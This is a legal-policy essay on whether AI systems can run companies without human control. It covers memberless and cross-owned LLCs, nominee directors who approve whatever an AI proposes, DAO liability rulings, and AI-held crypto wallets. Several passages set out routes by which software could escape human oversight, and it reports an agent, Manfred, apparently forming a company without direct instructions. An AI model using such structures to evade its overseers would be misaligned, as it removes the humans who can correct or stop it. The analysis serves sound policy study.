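
Most LLC statutes specify what happens to a company that loses its last member. The main template for these statutes, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, dissolves an LLC upon "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* describes the Act as the basis for more than twenty states' laws.

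Bayern argues that this is a default rule, which applies only if the operating agreement does not replace it. The uniform act lists the rules that an agreement cannot change, and the 90-day limit is not among them. The official comment on the 2013 version also treats the grounds for dissolution as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or by the state. On this reading, the shopkeeper could write into the operating agreement that the company continues without members.

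| Statute | What happens without members | Can the operating agreement change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform act | The company dissolves after 90 days | Yes, on Bayern's reading |
| Minnesota | The same, but only once a first member has joined | Yes, on Bayern's reading |
| New York | The company dissolves unless a successor steps in within 180 days | It can at least set a different period |
| Virginia | The statute sets no default deadline for finding a new member | There is no deadline to change |

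The uniform act supports Bayern's argument well, but New York's statute supports it less than Bayern suggests. Bayern quotes the statute's reference to 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Under the full clause, the company continues if, within that time, the last member's legal representative agrees to continue it and either becomes a member or names one. The clause is obviously meant to save a business whose only owner has died. An agreement that set the period at a thousand years would comply with the wording but defeat that purpose. Delaware's LLC statute has a similar clause with a default of 90 days.

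Even after dissolution, a company continues to exist while somebody sells its assets, pays its debts and deals with its lawsuits. Bayern points out that this can take years and that non-members can do it. Software might therefore run a dissolved company for some time, though its job would be to close the business.

### Two companies that own each other

A footnote in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) describes another route. The shopkeeper forms two LLCs, A and B, with identical agreements that defer to the software. She makes A a member of B and B a member of A, and then withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, so the 90 days never start to run. Each member is a legal person, as the statutes require, but no human owns or manages either company.

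Corporate law bars a similar arrangement, in which a company votes its own shares. Under Delaware's corporation statute, those shares carry no vote if the company holds them itself or through another corporation it controls. Otherwise, directors could use the company's money to buy shares and vote them to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes usually have no such rule.

LoPucki calls Bayern's reading of the law on memberless LLCs "questionable" but accepts that two LLCs that own each other can work under the same statutes. To test whether a Delaware corporation needs human directors, LoPucki formed one whose certificate of incorporation said that an LLC would manage it in place of a board. Delaware accepted the filing. Acceptance is weak evidence that the arrangement is valid, because a filing office does not rule on every clause it receives, but it does show that the office is unlikely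 to screen out such companies.

Bayern also describes a company whose human members would be nominees with no real power. Its founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join, under an agreement that requires 990 votes to change anything. If 20 members have promised to always vote no, at most 980 can vote yes, and the software stays in charge.

### Would a court accept it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued in a series of blog posts and a 2019 article that courts would not accept a company with no members. As Bayern reports the argument, New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company that lost all its members would no longer be an LLC. The uniform act refers to companies that members or managers run, which implies that somebody runs them. Scherer also thinks that legislators wrote these statutes for human businesses, and that judges would reject a literal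 reading that produced an absurd result.

Bayern's 2019 essay answers the definitional points fairly convincingly. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute provides for companies that temporarily have no members. The uniform act defines a member-managed company merely as one that is not manager-managed, so the term doesn't imply that any members exist. The uniform act and Virginia's statute also let someone form an LLC before it has members, as a "shelf" company kept until its creator is ready to use it. Scherer also relied on a 1934 ruling that dissolution extinguishes a corporation completely, but New York's highest court reversed that decision the following year.

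The argument from legislative purpose is harder to answer. A shelf company lacks members only until its first one joins, and a New York company that loses its last member has 180 days to admit a successor. Neither case shows that legislators wanted companies to operate permanently without members. Bayern replies that company law has repeatedly accepted structures that once seemed strange, and that a judge would need a practical reason to reject a permanently memberless company.

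To show how hard that reason would be to find, Bayern imagines a robot-run LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company. Bayern asks what legal claim the neighbours would have, and whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. These are good questions about the neighbours and the seller, but a court could treat the purchase as valid and still order someone to wind up the company.

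It is less clear who could ask a court to dissolve such a company. Under the uniform act, a member can apply to a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, but a memberless LLC has no member to apply. When two LLCs own each other, the only possible applicant for each is the other, which the same software runs. A customer who owed the company money might argue that it no longer existed, but even a dissolved company can collect its debts. The state can dissolve an LLC that fails to pay its fees or file its reports, but competent software would do both on time.

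No court appears to have ruled on a software-run company that has no members, or on two such companies that own each other. The cross-owned pair is more likely to survive a challenge because it satisfies the membership rule, while a memberless company depends on removing it. Delaware's 2026 draft for AI-run companies avoids the question by requiring each company to have a single member, either a person or an entity, according to Fortune (2026).

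### Why one state may be enough

American courts apply the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal affairs, wherever it trades. The US Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that "only one State should have the authority to regulate a corporation's internal affairs". Otherwise, a company trading in fifty states might have to follow fifty sets of rules about who its directors are and how its owners vote.

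The Delaware Supreme Court applied the doctrine strictly in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005). A California statute would have given one group of shareholders a separate vote on a merger, but the court refused to apply it because the company was incorporated in Delaware. The European Union has a related rule. In *Centros* (1999), its highest court held that Denmark had to register a branch of a British company even though its Danish owners had formed the company in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement.

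Bayern's argument therefore requires only one state to accept memberless companies. Suppose the shopkeeper forms her company in Virginia and it sells furniture in Ohio. If an Ohio court had to decide whether the company has members, or needs any, it would normally apply Virginia law. The company should register in Ohio as an out-of-state business, but Bayern notes that many companies fail to register in such cases, and that the usual consequence is little more than being unable to sue in that state until they do.

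The doctrine lets a company choose only the law that governs its internal affairs. If the Virginia company's delivery robot injured someone in Ohio, Ohio law would generally determine who was liable, and Ohio could also tax and license the business. Bans on AI managers are harder to classify. Ohio's House Bill 469 would void the appointment of an AI as a company's manager, but choosing managers is normally an internal affair, so the company could argue that the ban does not apply to it. Ohio could reply that it will not recognise such an appointment even if Virginia law allows it.

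### Why LoPucki expects criminals to use them

LoPucki largely agrees with Bayern that the law permits companies without human controllers, but thinks they would be dangerous. *Algorithmic Entities* argues that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller is most useful. A program can already extort money and take payment in cryptocurrency, but it cannot lease a building or open a bank account in its own name. It could use a false human identity, but that requires fraud and may fail when someone asks to meet the person. A company gives the program a lawful identity that is familiar to other businesses, and the company can send a different employee to every meeting.

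Bayern sees little extra risk in a company with no human members, because a program can already do the same things with one willing human helper. LoPucki replies that even a very bad person will refuse to do some things, while a program may have no limits on whom it harms. The police can also threaten a human controller with prison, and friends or relatives can pressure that person.

Copying makes enforcement even harder. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban such companies. If a program formed one company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

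People might set up a company with no human members to fund a cause, harass an opponent, or have their wishes carried out after they die. Some might want to avoid blame. A founder who told the software running the company only to maximise profit and then gave up control might escape conviction for a crime it later committed, because prosecutors could not prove that the founder intended the crime.

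LoPucki's case is weaker for criminals who only want money, because they need some way to receive the proceeds, which leaves a trail, and a shell company they secretly control already serves them well. It is stronger for people who don't expect to be paid, and for software that sets up companies for purposes of its own. Memberless companies would also have a worse incentive problem than the AI subsidiary that worries Brakel, because they have no owner who loses money when they fail, whereas a parent company at least loses what it invested in a failed subsidiary.

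LoPucki also doubted that governments could identify these companies, because most US states did not ask who owned a new one. Congress later required many companies to report their owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted those formed in the United States.

### Did Manfred form its own company?

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had formed a company without direct instructions to do so. JBizNews reports that ClawBank cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. According to Claw Times, Manfred also filled in a federal tax form, received an employer identification number within seconds, and opened an insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet.

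The reports rely on statements by ClawBank and its founder, Justice Conder, a developer in Kent, Ohio. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* is appropriately cautious, writing that the AI "purportedly" formed the business without direct human intervention. The others disagree about the legally important details:

- *The member.* None of these reports names one. Claw Times says that the company belongs to the agent itself, which is legally impossible.
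- *The signature.* BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) says that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times says that a human has to co-sign the initial filing. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says that Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor, but gives no source.
- *The bank account.* Manfred may well be able to move the money. But BlockEden.xyz points out that banks must identify the people behind a business account, so the bank presumably accepted a human's documents unless it made an exception that nobody has explained.

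The tax number is the best evidence that a human was involved. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require every applicant except a government body to name a human "responsible party". This person must own or control the company and be able to direct how its money is used. If Manfred's form was accurate, a human had ultimate control of Aineko LLC. ClawBank has said only that ownership and tax rules still apply "where required", and has not publicly identified the responsible party.

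A comparable service automates almost all of such a filing. In Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude*, a founder describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude filed the papers for a Delaware LLC and applied for its tax number. The founder says the only step that needed a human was proving his or her identity with a social security number, a driving licence and a selfie. Manfred probably did something similar. This suggests that an AI can handle the paperwork of forming a company, but it is not evidence that a company can exist without an owner.

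Tax rules would also be an obstacle for a founder who followed Bayern's four steps. A company with a tax number has 60 days to report a change of responsible party, and the replacement must be a human with real control. A memberless company run by software has no such person. The company might still exist under state law, but it could not truthfully report a new responsible party unless a human had power over its money.

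## Who is responsible for a decentralized autonomous organization?

No court appears to have ruled on an LLC with no members, but American judges have had to decide who is responsible for several decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). A DAO holds its funds and applies its rules through programs on a blockchain, a shared transaction record maintained by many computers. None of these DAOs had registered as a company, so the judges had to determine their legal status from general law.

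### How a DAO works

A DAO keeps its money in a shared treasury, and programs called smart contracts control payments from it. People take part by holding governance tokens, which anyone can usually buy. A holder can propose, for example, that the DAO hire a developer or raise a fee, and the holders then vote, normally with one vote per token. If the proposal gets enough votes, the DAO adopts it.

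Lido DAO, a large example, lets customers earn rewards for helping to verify transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Doing this alone takes technical skill and a deposit of 32 units of the cryptocurrency Ether, worth about $99,000 in November 2024. Lido pools smaller deposits, and its token holders choose who does the verifying. Customers get 90% of the rewards, the verifiers get 5% and Lido keeps 5%. An investor who sued Lido in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California alleged that it had more than $30 billion on deposit and over 70 employees (*Samuels v. Lido DAO*, 2024).

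Token holders could let an AI make decisions, for instance by adopting a smart contract that pays whomever the AI selects. An AI could also vote, because the voting software checks which digital wallet holds the tokens, not who or what operates the wallet. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents already trade and take part in governance on blockchains, although only a few isolated studies have examined their role in governance.

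### Three cases about unregistered DAOs

The bZx DAO ran a service for lending cryptocurrency and trading with borrowed money. Until August 2021 the service belonged to a company, bZeroX LLC, which then transferred its assets to the DAO and dissolved. Kyle Kistner, a co-founder, said on a public call that if regulators asked them to comply, they could do nothing "because we've given it all to the community". That November a developer opened a Word document attached to a fraudulent email, which allowed a hacker to steal the developer's private key, the secret code that authorises transfers, and take about $55 million of users' money. The DAO approved a compensation plan, but the victims alleged that full repayment would take thousands of years.

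Nineteen people who had lost $1.7 million in total sued for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California. Under California law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they don't intend to. Each partner is liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a creditor can collect everything from one partner, who must then try to recover the others' shares. The plaintiffs alleged that bZx token holders could vote on how to run the business and pay themselves from the treasury. The judge held that these allegations were enough to describe a partnership among all token holders, and let the case continue against Kistner and two investors. The judge dismissed the claims against two companies connected with the founders because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged facts suggesting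 that the companies held tokens. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, cites this ruling as a reason to create a new legal form for AI-run companies, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, accused Ooki DAO, the successor to the bZx DAO, of running an illegal trading platform. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the federal statute on commodity trading. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, so the CFTC won by default. According to a statement by the CFTC (2023), the judge imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website shut down. The CFTC had already found the two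 founders liable, as members of the DAO, for any debts arising from its violations.

In the Lido case, Andrew Samuels bought about 132 tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued Lido, arguing that it should have registered the tokens as securities. Lido's founders were abroad or could not be found, so he also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens. A company called Dolphin argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was just autonomous software. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that a group that votes, keeps a treasury and hires staff is "an entity run by people". He kept three of the firms in the case because they had allegedly taken part in governance or said they would. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because it had allegedly done little more than buy tokens.

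### Who counts as a member?

All three judges were willing to treat an unregistered DAO as a group that the law can hold liable, but the cases differ on who belongs to it. In the bZx case, holding a single token was enough. The CFTC relied on voting, reasoning that people who vote their tokens have voluntarily joined the group, according to Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*. Samuels argued that Lido's partners were only those with enough tokens to take a meaningful part in running it. The choice matters because under the bZx approach, Samuels would have been a partner in Lido and personally liable for its debts.

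These are weak precedents. The bZx and Lido rulings decided only that the claims could proceed if the alleged facts were true, and Chhabria expressly left open whether the partnership might include only the founders or every token holder. The Ooki judge heard arguments from outside groups but none from a defendant. Later rulings have mostly concerned other questions. In September 2025, the court refused to send the Lido dispute to arbitration because the request came after months of litigation (Donoho, 2025, *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*). In February 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that the developers of a decentralized exchange were not legally the sellers of the tokens traded on it, which may limit some investors' claims but does not determine who is a partner. No court appears to have decided after a trial whether a DAO's token holders are partners.

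Even so, the bZx and Lido rulings show that when a business has no registered form, the default law can make the people behind it liable without limit. This supports the argument that non-personhood keeps humans responsible. If an AI agent voted with tokens that the furniture shopkeeper had paid for, a court would probably treat her as the holder, since the AI cannot own them.

The approach would work less well for a DAO with hardly any people involved. Chhabria rejected Dolphin's argument because Lido had human voters and employees. If AI agents cast all the votes and did all the work, Dolphin's description would be much more accurate. A partnership also needs at least two persons, and AI systems do not count as persons. A claimant would have to pursue whoever owned the tokens or set up the DAO, and might not be able to identify either.

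Unlimited liability can also discourage people from taking responsibility. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer at the cryptocurrency firm Grayscale, told Blockworks (*Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*) that anyone who appeared in court for Ooki DAO might have been identified as a member and become personally liable. Chhabria's ruling could have a similar effect, since the only investment firm dismissed from the case was the one with no alleged part in governance. Roman masters had the same reason not to get involved in a slave's business, because they owed more if they did.

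The penalties have practical limits too. A judge can order a hosting company to take down a DAO's website, but no single company hosts the programs on a public blockchain.

### Statutes that give DAOs limited liability

A DAO can avoid the partnership rules by registering under a statute that makes it a separate legal person. If the bZx DAO had registered as an LLC, its victims could have claimed against its treasury, and perhaps against anyone who was personally careless, but generally not against other token holders.

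Wyoming passed the first such law in the United States in 2021. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* originally let a DAO choose to be "algorithmically managed", which gave its smart contracts the legal power to manage it. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) removed that option. The members now manage the DAO, alone or together with smart contracts, and every smart contract it uses must be updatable. The DAO must dissolve if all its members withdraw, or if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Any interested party can ask a court to enforce this, whereas it is unclear who could do so for a memberless LLC.

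The 2026 text of Wyoming Statutes *§ 17-31-114* still contained the rule on human control, which comes closer than the other US statutes discussed here to requiring a human principal. However, the act doesn't define control. A person with most of the votes clearly has it, but it is much less clear whether anyone does if 10,000 people hold equal shares, or if one person could replace the software but never looks at what it does. The rule also applies only to LLCs that choose DAO status, so a founder who wanted a company without human control could register an ordinary LLC and try Bayern's method instead.

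Wyoming also has a separate legal form for nonprofit DAOs, which the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) revised. A nonprofit DAO needs at least 100 members. It can make a profit but cannot distribute it to members as dividends, though it can pay them reasonable compensation for their work, including for voting. Members do not have to be human, since "person" in Wyoming law generally includes companies. The DAO may also adopt software that nobody can change.

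Tennessee's 2022 statute is closer to Wyoming's original law. It requires a DAO to have at least one member, which can be a company, and lets the DAO choose management by smart contract. Utah, by contrast, requires at least one of those who form a DAO to be an individual, whose name and address go on the certificate, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. Utah Statutes' *§ 48-5-306* also requires a legal representative for tasks that the DAO can't carry out on the blockchain. But the DAO needs no board or other administrator unless its by-laws require one, and Utah Business' *Utah leads out with DAO-recognizing legislation* reports that members are not liable for the DAO's obligations.

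| Law | Minimum membership | Must a human be involved? | Representative | Role of software in management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming DAO LLC | 1 member | Yes, at least one must have control | Registered agent | Can share management with members |
| Wyoming nonprofit DAO | 100 members | Not expressly | Optional agent for legal papers | Rules can include smart contracts and voting algorithms |
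| Tennessee | 1 member | Not expressly | Registered agent | Can manage the DAO |
| Utah | 1 or more organisers | Yes, one organiser | Legal representative and registered agent | No administrator needed by default |

The Marshall Islands has let DAOs from anywhere register as LLCs since 2022. Its law lets them use smart contracts in their management, but it requires them to have a registered agent in the country and requires large token holders to identify themselves.

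A registered agent is a weak safeguard. It is often a company that receives legal papers for thousands of clients and has no say in what they do. Utah's legal representative may do more, such as signing a lease, but carrying out token holders' votes does not give the representative the power to refuse.

Tennessee and Utah are also two of the four states whose statutes deny personhood to AI, but a software-run DAO conflicts with those statutes no more than any other AI-run company does.

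### How much power do ordinary token holders have?

In practice, a few holders often control a DAO. Lido created one billion tokens, put 36% of them in its treasury and gave the other 64% to its founders and early investors. Paradigm, one of the firms that Samuels sued, later bought 100 million. Dragonfly, another defendant, used its tokens to vote for a proposal to sell it more tokens. Samuels held 132 tokens, or about one vote in every 7.6 million. The complaint alleges that the founders and early institutional investors still hold a majority.

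These are one claimant's allegations about one DAO, but wider evidence is consistent with them. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis examined ten major DAOs in 2022 and found that in several of them, less than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Such counts can overstate concentration, because an exchange's wallet may hold tokens for thousands of customers, or understate it, because one person can spread tokens over many wallets.

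Someone can also control a decentralized autonomous organization without votes. In the bZx case, token holders were supposedly in charge, but a key obtained through one developer's laptop gave the thief access to all the users' funds on two of the three blockchains where the service ran.

Most existing DAOs therefore have identifiable humans with real power, even when their founders say they have given control to the community. An AI could change this with far less than a majority of the tokens, since many holders never vote. If a typical vote involves 15% of a DAO's tokens, AI agents that control 8% of all the tokens and vote together will win every vote with that turnout. Humans may own all the tokens, including those the agents vote with, and could still outvote the agents if enough of them took part. In this respect they would be much like the shareholders Berle and Means described.

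## Can a nominee human satisfy the rule while an AI decides?

A founder who wants software to run a business can register an ordinary company and pay a nominee to be its director in name only, without needing an untested structure such as an LLC without members. Nominees can also be shareholders or members. Much of the trade in nominees is lawful. Some owners want privacy, and others need a director who lives in the country where they register.

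A nominee can satisfy a rule that requires a human because a company register records who holds an office, not how that person makes decisions. If the law requires a human director, a human who signs the form meets the requirement, and the registry does not monitor board meetings afterwards.

Traditionally, a nominee takes orders from a hidden person, whom investigators may eventually find by questioning the nominee or following the payments. If the nominee signs whatever an AI proposes, there may be nobody else to find. Suppose the owner of the furniture company retires, pays a student a small fee to be its only director and leaves the AI to run it. The owner's name can appear truthfully in every record, but neither she nor the student makes the decisions.

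### Twenty-eight directors, 21,500 companies

In 2012 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the Guardian and the BBC identified 28 nominee directors who together fronted more than 21,500 companies, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012). That averages about 770 companies each, so a nominee who worked 1,800 hours a year on nothing else could give each company about 2 hours and 20 minutes. Some gave much less. KUNC (2012) reported the investigators' account of a courier who regularly took batches of company papers overseas to a nominee who signed them for cash.

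Sellers of nominee services advertise the nominee's ignorance. ICIJ found that one firm in Panama promised clients directors who would be "completely ignorant to the happenings of your corporation". ICIJ's figures show that one person can hold hundreds of directorships for years without running any of the companies. The figures come largely from leaked files, so they don't measure what share of companies use nominees.

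### How easy is it to buy an untraceable company?

The best evidence comes from a field experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, reported in *Global Shell Games*. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. In each email they asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm required. International standards require the authorities to be able to trace a company to its real owners, which in practice depends on these firms checking their customers.

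The researchers varied the emails at random. In the baseline version the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In other versions the customer was a government procurement consultant from a country known for corruption, or a consultant to Muslim charities with links to a country associated with terrorism. Some emails mentioned the identification rule, with or without the penalties for breaking it, and some offered extra money for confidentiality. The table shows the percentage of emails in the international sample that led to each result.

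| Customer or message | No ID required | Some ID | Certified photo ID | Refusal | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Mentioned the rule | 9.0 | 16.4 | 16.9 | 9.2 | 48.6 |
| Mentioned the rule and penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Offered extra money | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
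| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |

Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identity documents. On average, a customer outside the United States had to approach about 12 firms to get an offer that required none. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as Britain and the United States. American firms seldom replied, but 41.5% of those that did required no identification.

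Reminding firms of the rule had little effect. Offering them extra money made them less likely to demand certified documents, but it also reduced the share that asked for no documents, so it did not clearly make anonymous companies easier to get.

The researchers collected offers without buying the companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. But they approached the firms entirely by email under invented names. An AI agent could do the same, and sending a dozen emails would hardly slow it down.

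A second round in 2020–21 found no improvement. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that 10% of approaches produced an offer with no identification, against 8.7% in the first round. They warn that the two lists of firms differed, so the small rise may mean nothing. Banks did not make up for the lax checks. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) asked banks around the world to open accounts for shell companies, and the banks treated risky and harmless customers almost alike.

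### A nominee who went to prison

Singapore requires every company to have a director who lives there, which creates steady demand for local nominees. The Singapore High Court's *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2025) concerned an accountant who had set up or become a director of 384 companies, mainly for foreign clients, at roughly S$1,000 to S$1,400 a year. When he could not keep up, he recruited an unemployed man, Er Beng Hwa, who became a director of 186 companies for S$50 a year per company.

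Neither man knew what the companies did. In 2020 fraudsters moved stolen money through two of them, including more than US$2 million from three victims. Zheng pleaded guilty to failing to use reasonable diligence as a director and to helping Er do the same. A lower court gave him fines totalling S$8,500. On appeal, the High Court replaced the fines with ten months in prison and kept his five-year ban on being a director. Er paid a S$4,000 fine in a separate case.

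Zheng's contracts exempted him from taking part in managing the companies. The judges counted those terms against him because they showed he had planned from the start to neglect his duties. They also held that the main harm was providing a company ready for others to abuse, whatever anyone later did with it. On that reasoning, a nominee who approved everything an AI proposed could commit the offence even if the AI harmed nobody.

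In practice, authorities usually investigate nominee arrangements only after someone has lost money. Alkhatib reports in *Jail for man who had firm opened in his name* (2026) that a Singaporean soldier was sentenced to 11 months in jail in September 2026 after his company's account received US$274,945 from scams. People who organise nominee services can also be jailed. Two former directors of a company-services firm were sentenced to ten months each for abetting their nominees' breaches, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Former Directors Of Corporate Service Provider Jailed For Companies Act Offences* (2025).

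Ignorance has protected nominees elsewhere. Findley and colleagues recount the case of a New Zealand shell company whose leased plane Thai authorities found carrying North Korean arms in 2009. A court convicted the company's nominee director on 74 counts of giving a false address, but quickly released her once it became clear she knew of no other crimes.

A nominee may also be unable to resign, even though the safeguard depends on a human who can withdraw permission. *Jobless woman stuck with company directorships she cannot legally quit* (Rakshika, 2026) describes a woman who took on more than a dozen directorships through her job at a company-services firm. She cannot leave them, partly because nobody can reach the foreign directors.

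### Duties, identity checks and registers

British law imposes similar duties, although breaching them is not usually a crime. Under the Companies Act 2006, every company must have at least one human director. Directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, and any term that exempts them from liability for negligence or breach of duty is void. In a case about nominees on Sark, a small island in the English Channel, a judge said courts would not tolerate people who became directors of many companies and then abandoned all responsibility. The journalist David Leigh found that the nominees simply moved elsewhere.

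Some American companies can go further than Zheng's contracts tried to. Delaware lets an LLC's operating agreement remove managers' duties of care and loyalty, leaving only a basic obligation to deal in good faith, so a nominee manager there could lawfully agree to do almost nothing.

Since November 18, 2025, Britain has also required directors to verify their identity. New directors must do so before taking office, and existing ones had up to a year. About 90% of live companies now comply, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). This improves a register that once included an obviously fictitious person. The check makes it harder for anyone to invent a director or use a stolen identity, including an AI agent trying to register a company without human help.

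Identity verification does much less about real people who lend their names. A person usually verifies once and receives a Companies House code to use for every company role, so a nominee with 500 directorships needs only one check. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) reports its first three convictions, with fines of £80 to £307. One of the three, who had taken part in board decisions and signed the accounts, was apparently doing a director's job without having verified her identity. A nominee who had verified her identity but never opened the accounts would have passed.

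Governments created beneficial ownership registers to find the person behind the nominee. A beneficial owner is a human who ultimately owns or controls a company. Britain's register covers anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, the power to appoint or remove directors, or other influence over key decisions, according to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026). The EU's highest court ended general public access to such registers in 2022, though authorities and people with a legitimate interest can still use them.

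The United States has largely abandoned its register of beneficial owners. An interim rule exempted domestic companies in March 2025 (CU Times, 2025). In August 2026, the U.S. Treasury made the exemption permanent and announced that the government would delete what US persons had already filed (*FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report. An American company with a nominee director therefore has no federal record of who owns or controls it, except what it tells its bank and the tax authority.

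### What would these rules catch if software decided?

Most rules against nominees assume that another person gives the orders. British law, for example, treats a person as a "shadow director" if the directors usually follow that person's instructions, and a shadow director can be liable like a real one. Singapore's definition of a nominee likewise refers to a director who usually follows another person's wishes. An AI is not a person, so neither definition applies when a director follows an AI's instructions.

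| British rule | Nominee obeys a hidden human | Nominee approves whatever an AI proposes |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human director | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Identity check | Satisfied by the nominee | Satisfied by the nominee |
| Ownership register | Broken if the company conceals the hidden human | Can be complete and accurate |
| Shadow director rules | Hidden human may be liable | Do not apply to the AI |
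| Duties of judgment and care | Nominee probably in breach | Depends on how she supervises the AI |

The register may still be useful, because it can identify an owner with the power to replace the AI or shut it down. But a British company with no human owner or controller can lawfully state that it has no registrable controller. Under EU rules, such a company names its senior managers instead, who could include the nominee.

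That leaves directors' duties, which are a less certain protection than Zheng's case suggests. A director may delegate work, and nobody expects the head of a large company to check every order. If an AI has a better record than its director, she could argue that following it was the careful thing to do. The duty of care is meant to prevent foolish decisions, and it does not require a human to make each decision. Britain's separate duty of independent judgment is closer to what people worried about AI want, but a director does not breach it by acting in a way the company's constitution authorises. A founder could try to write a constitution that requires directors to follow the software. The director would still owe reasonable care, and no court appears to have decided how much of an AI's work she would have to check.

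These duties are also hard to enforce. In Britain a director owes them to the company, so the claim usually belongs to the company, and an AI that runs the company has no obvious reason to sue its own nominee. Shareholders can sometimes sue on the company's behalf, and a liquidator can do so after it fails, but probably nobody will sue if the company makes money and pays its bills.

### How could anyone tell that a director exercises judgment?

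The Singapore judges' sentencing factors also work as a rough test of whether a director is supervising a company. They include how far she looked into its business and clients, and whether she reviewed its bank transactions. A court or regulator could question her about these in person, without her software. Zheng could not have said what one of the companies sold or who its customers were. The number of companies a director serves and what they pay her also matter, since S$50 a year is too little to pay for proper supervision.

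Records of a director's decisions are harder to interpret. If she has approved all 1,000 of an AI's proposals, she may be a nominee, or the proposals may all have been good. Written reasons prove little, because the AI can draft them. The time she spent on each decision can expose the worst cases, as it did at Cigna, but she can inflate the recorded time by leaving a document open without reading it.

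An outside examiner could instead insert deliberate mistakes among the AI's proposals before any of them take effect. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. Suppose an attentive director spots 80% of such mistakes. The chance that she misses three in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%, while someone who signs everything will miss all three. If a careful director would spot only half, the chance of missing five in a row is still only about 3%. However, the director could pass the test by having a second AI look for the mistakes. The company might be safer as a result, but software would still be doing the judging.

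Passing such a test would also matter little if the nominee could not act on what she found. In Zheng's case, the foreign director of one company was the only person authorised to sign for its bank accounts, so Er could not have blocked a payment even if he had noticed it. A director who can stop the AI's payments has more influence, but only while she keeps the job. If the owner can replace her with another S$50 nominee whenever she refuses to sign, her refusal will only delay the payment by a few days.

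## Can an AI hold money that it does not legally own?

An AI cannot open a bank account in its own name, but creating a cryptocurrency wallet requires no proof of identity. According to a US appeals court ruling, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), anyone who has a wallet's address and private key can control it. Software can store and use a key as easily as a human can, so an AI can control money it does not legally own. The furniture shop's AI agent already does this, but the shopkeeper can cancel its card. If the agent had a wallet instead, she could stop it from spending only if she had kept some power over the wallet.

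### Who keeps the key?

In many systems, a company keeps the key and makes payments when the agent requests them. Coinbase, a large American cryptocurrency exchange, launched such a product in 2026. Lourdesamy, in *Coinbase Launches 'Agentic Wallets' to Power Autonomous AI Payments*, reports that the keys stay within Coinbase's infrastructure and that the wallets have spending limits. The agent pays on a user's behalf, so the user should normally legally own the money.

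Other systems give the agent and its owner separate keys. TON Docs, the documentation for the TON blockchain, describes a wallet in which the agent's key fully controls whatever the owner puts there. The owner's main wallet has a different key, and the owner can cancel the agent's key at any time. Some wallets instead require both keys for every payment, or for any payment above a certain size. These tools are still new. Xia and colleagues found that only 2 of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final.

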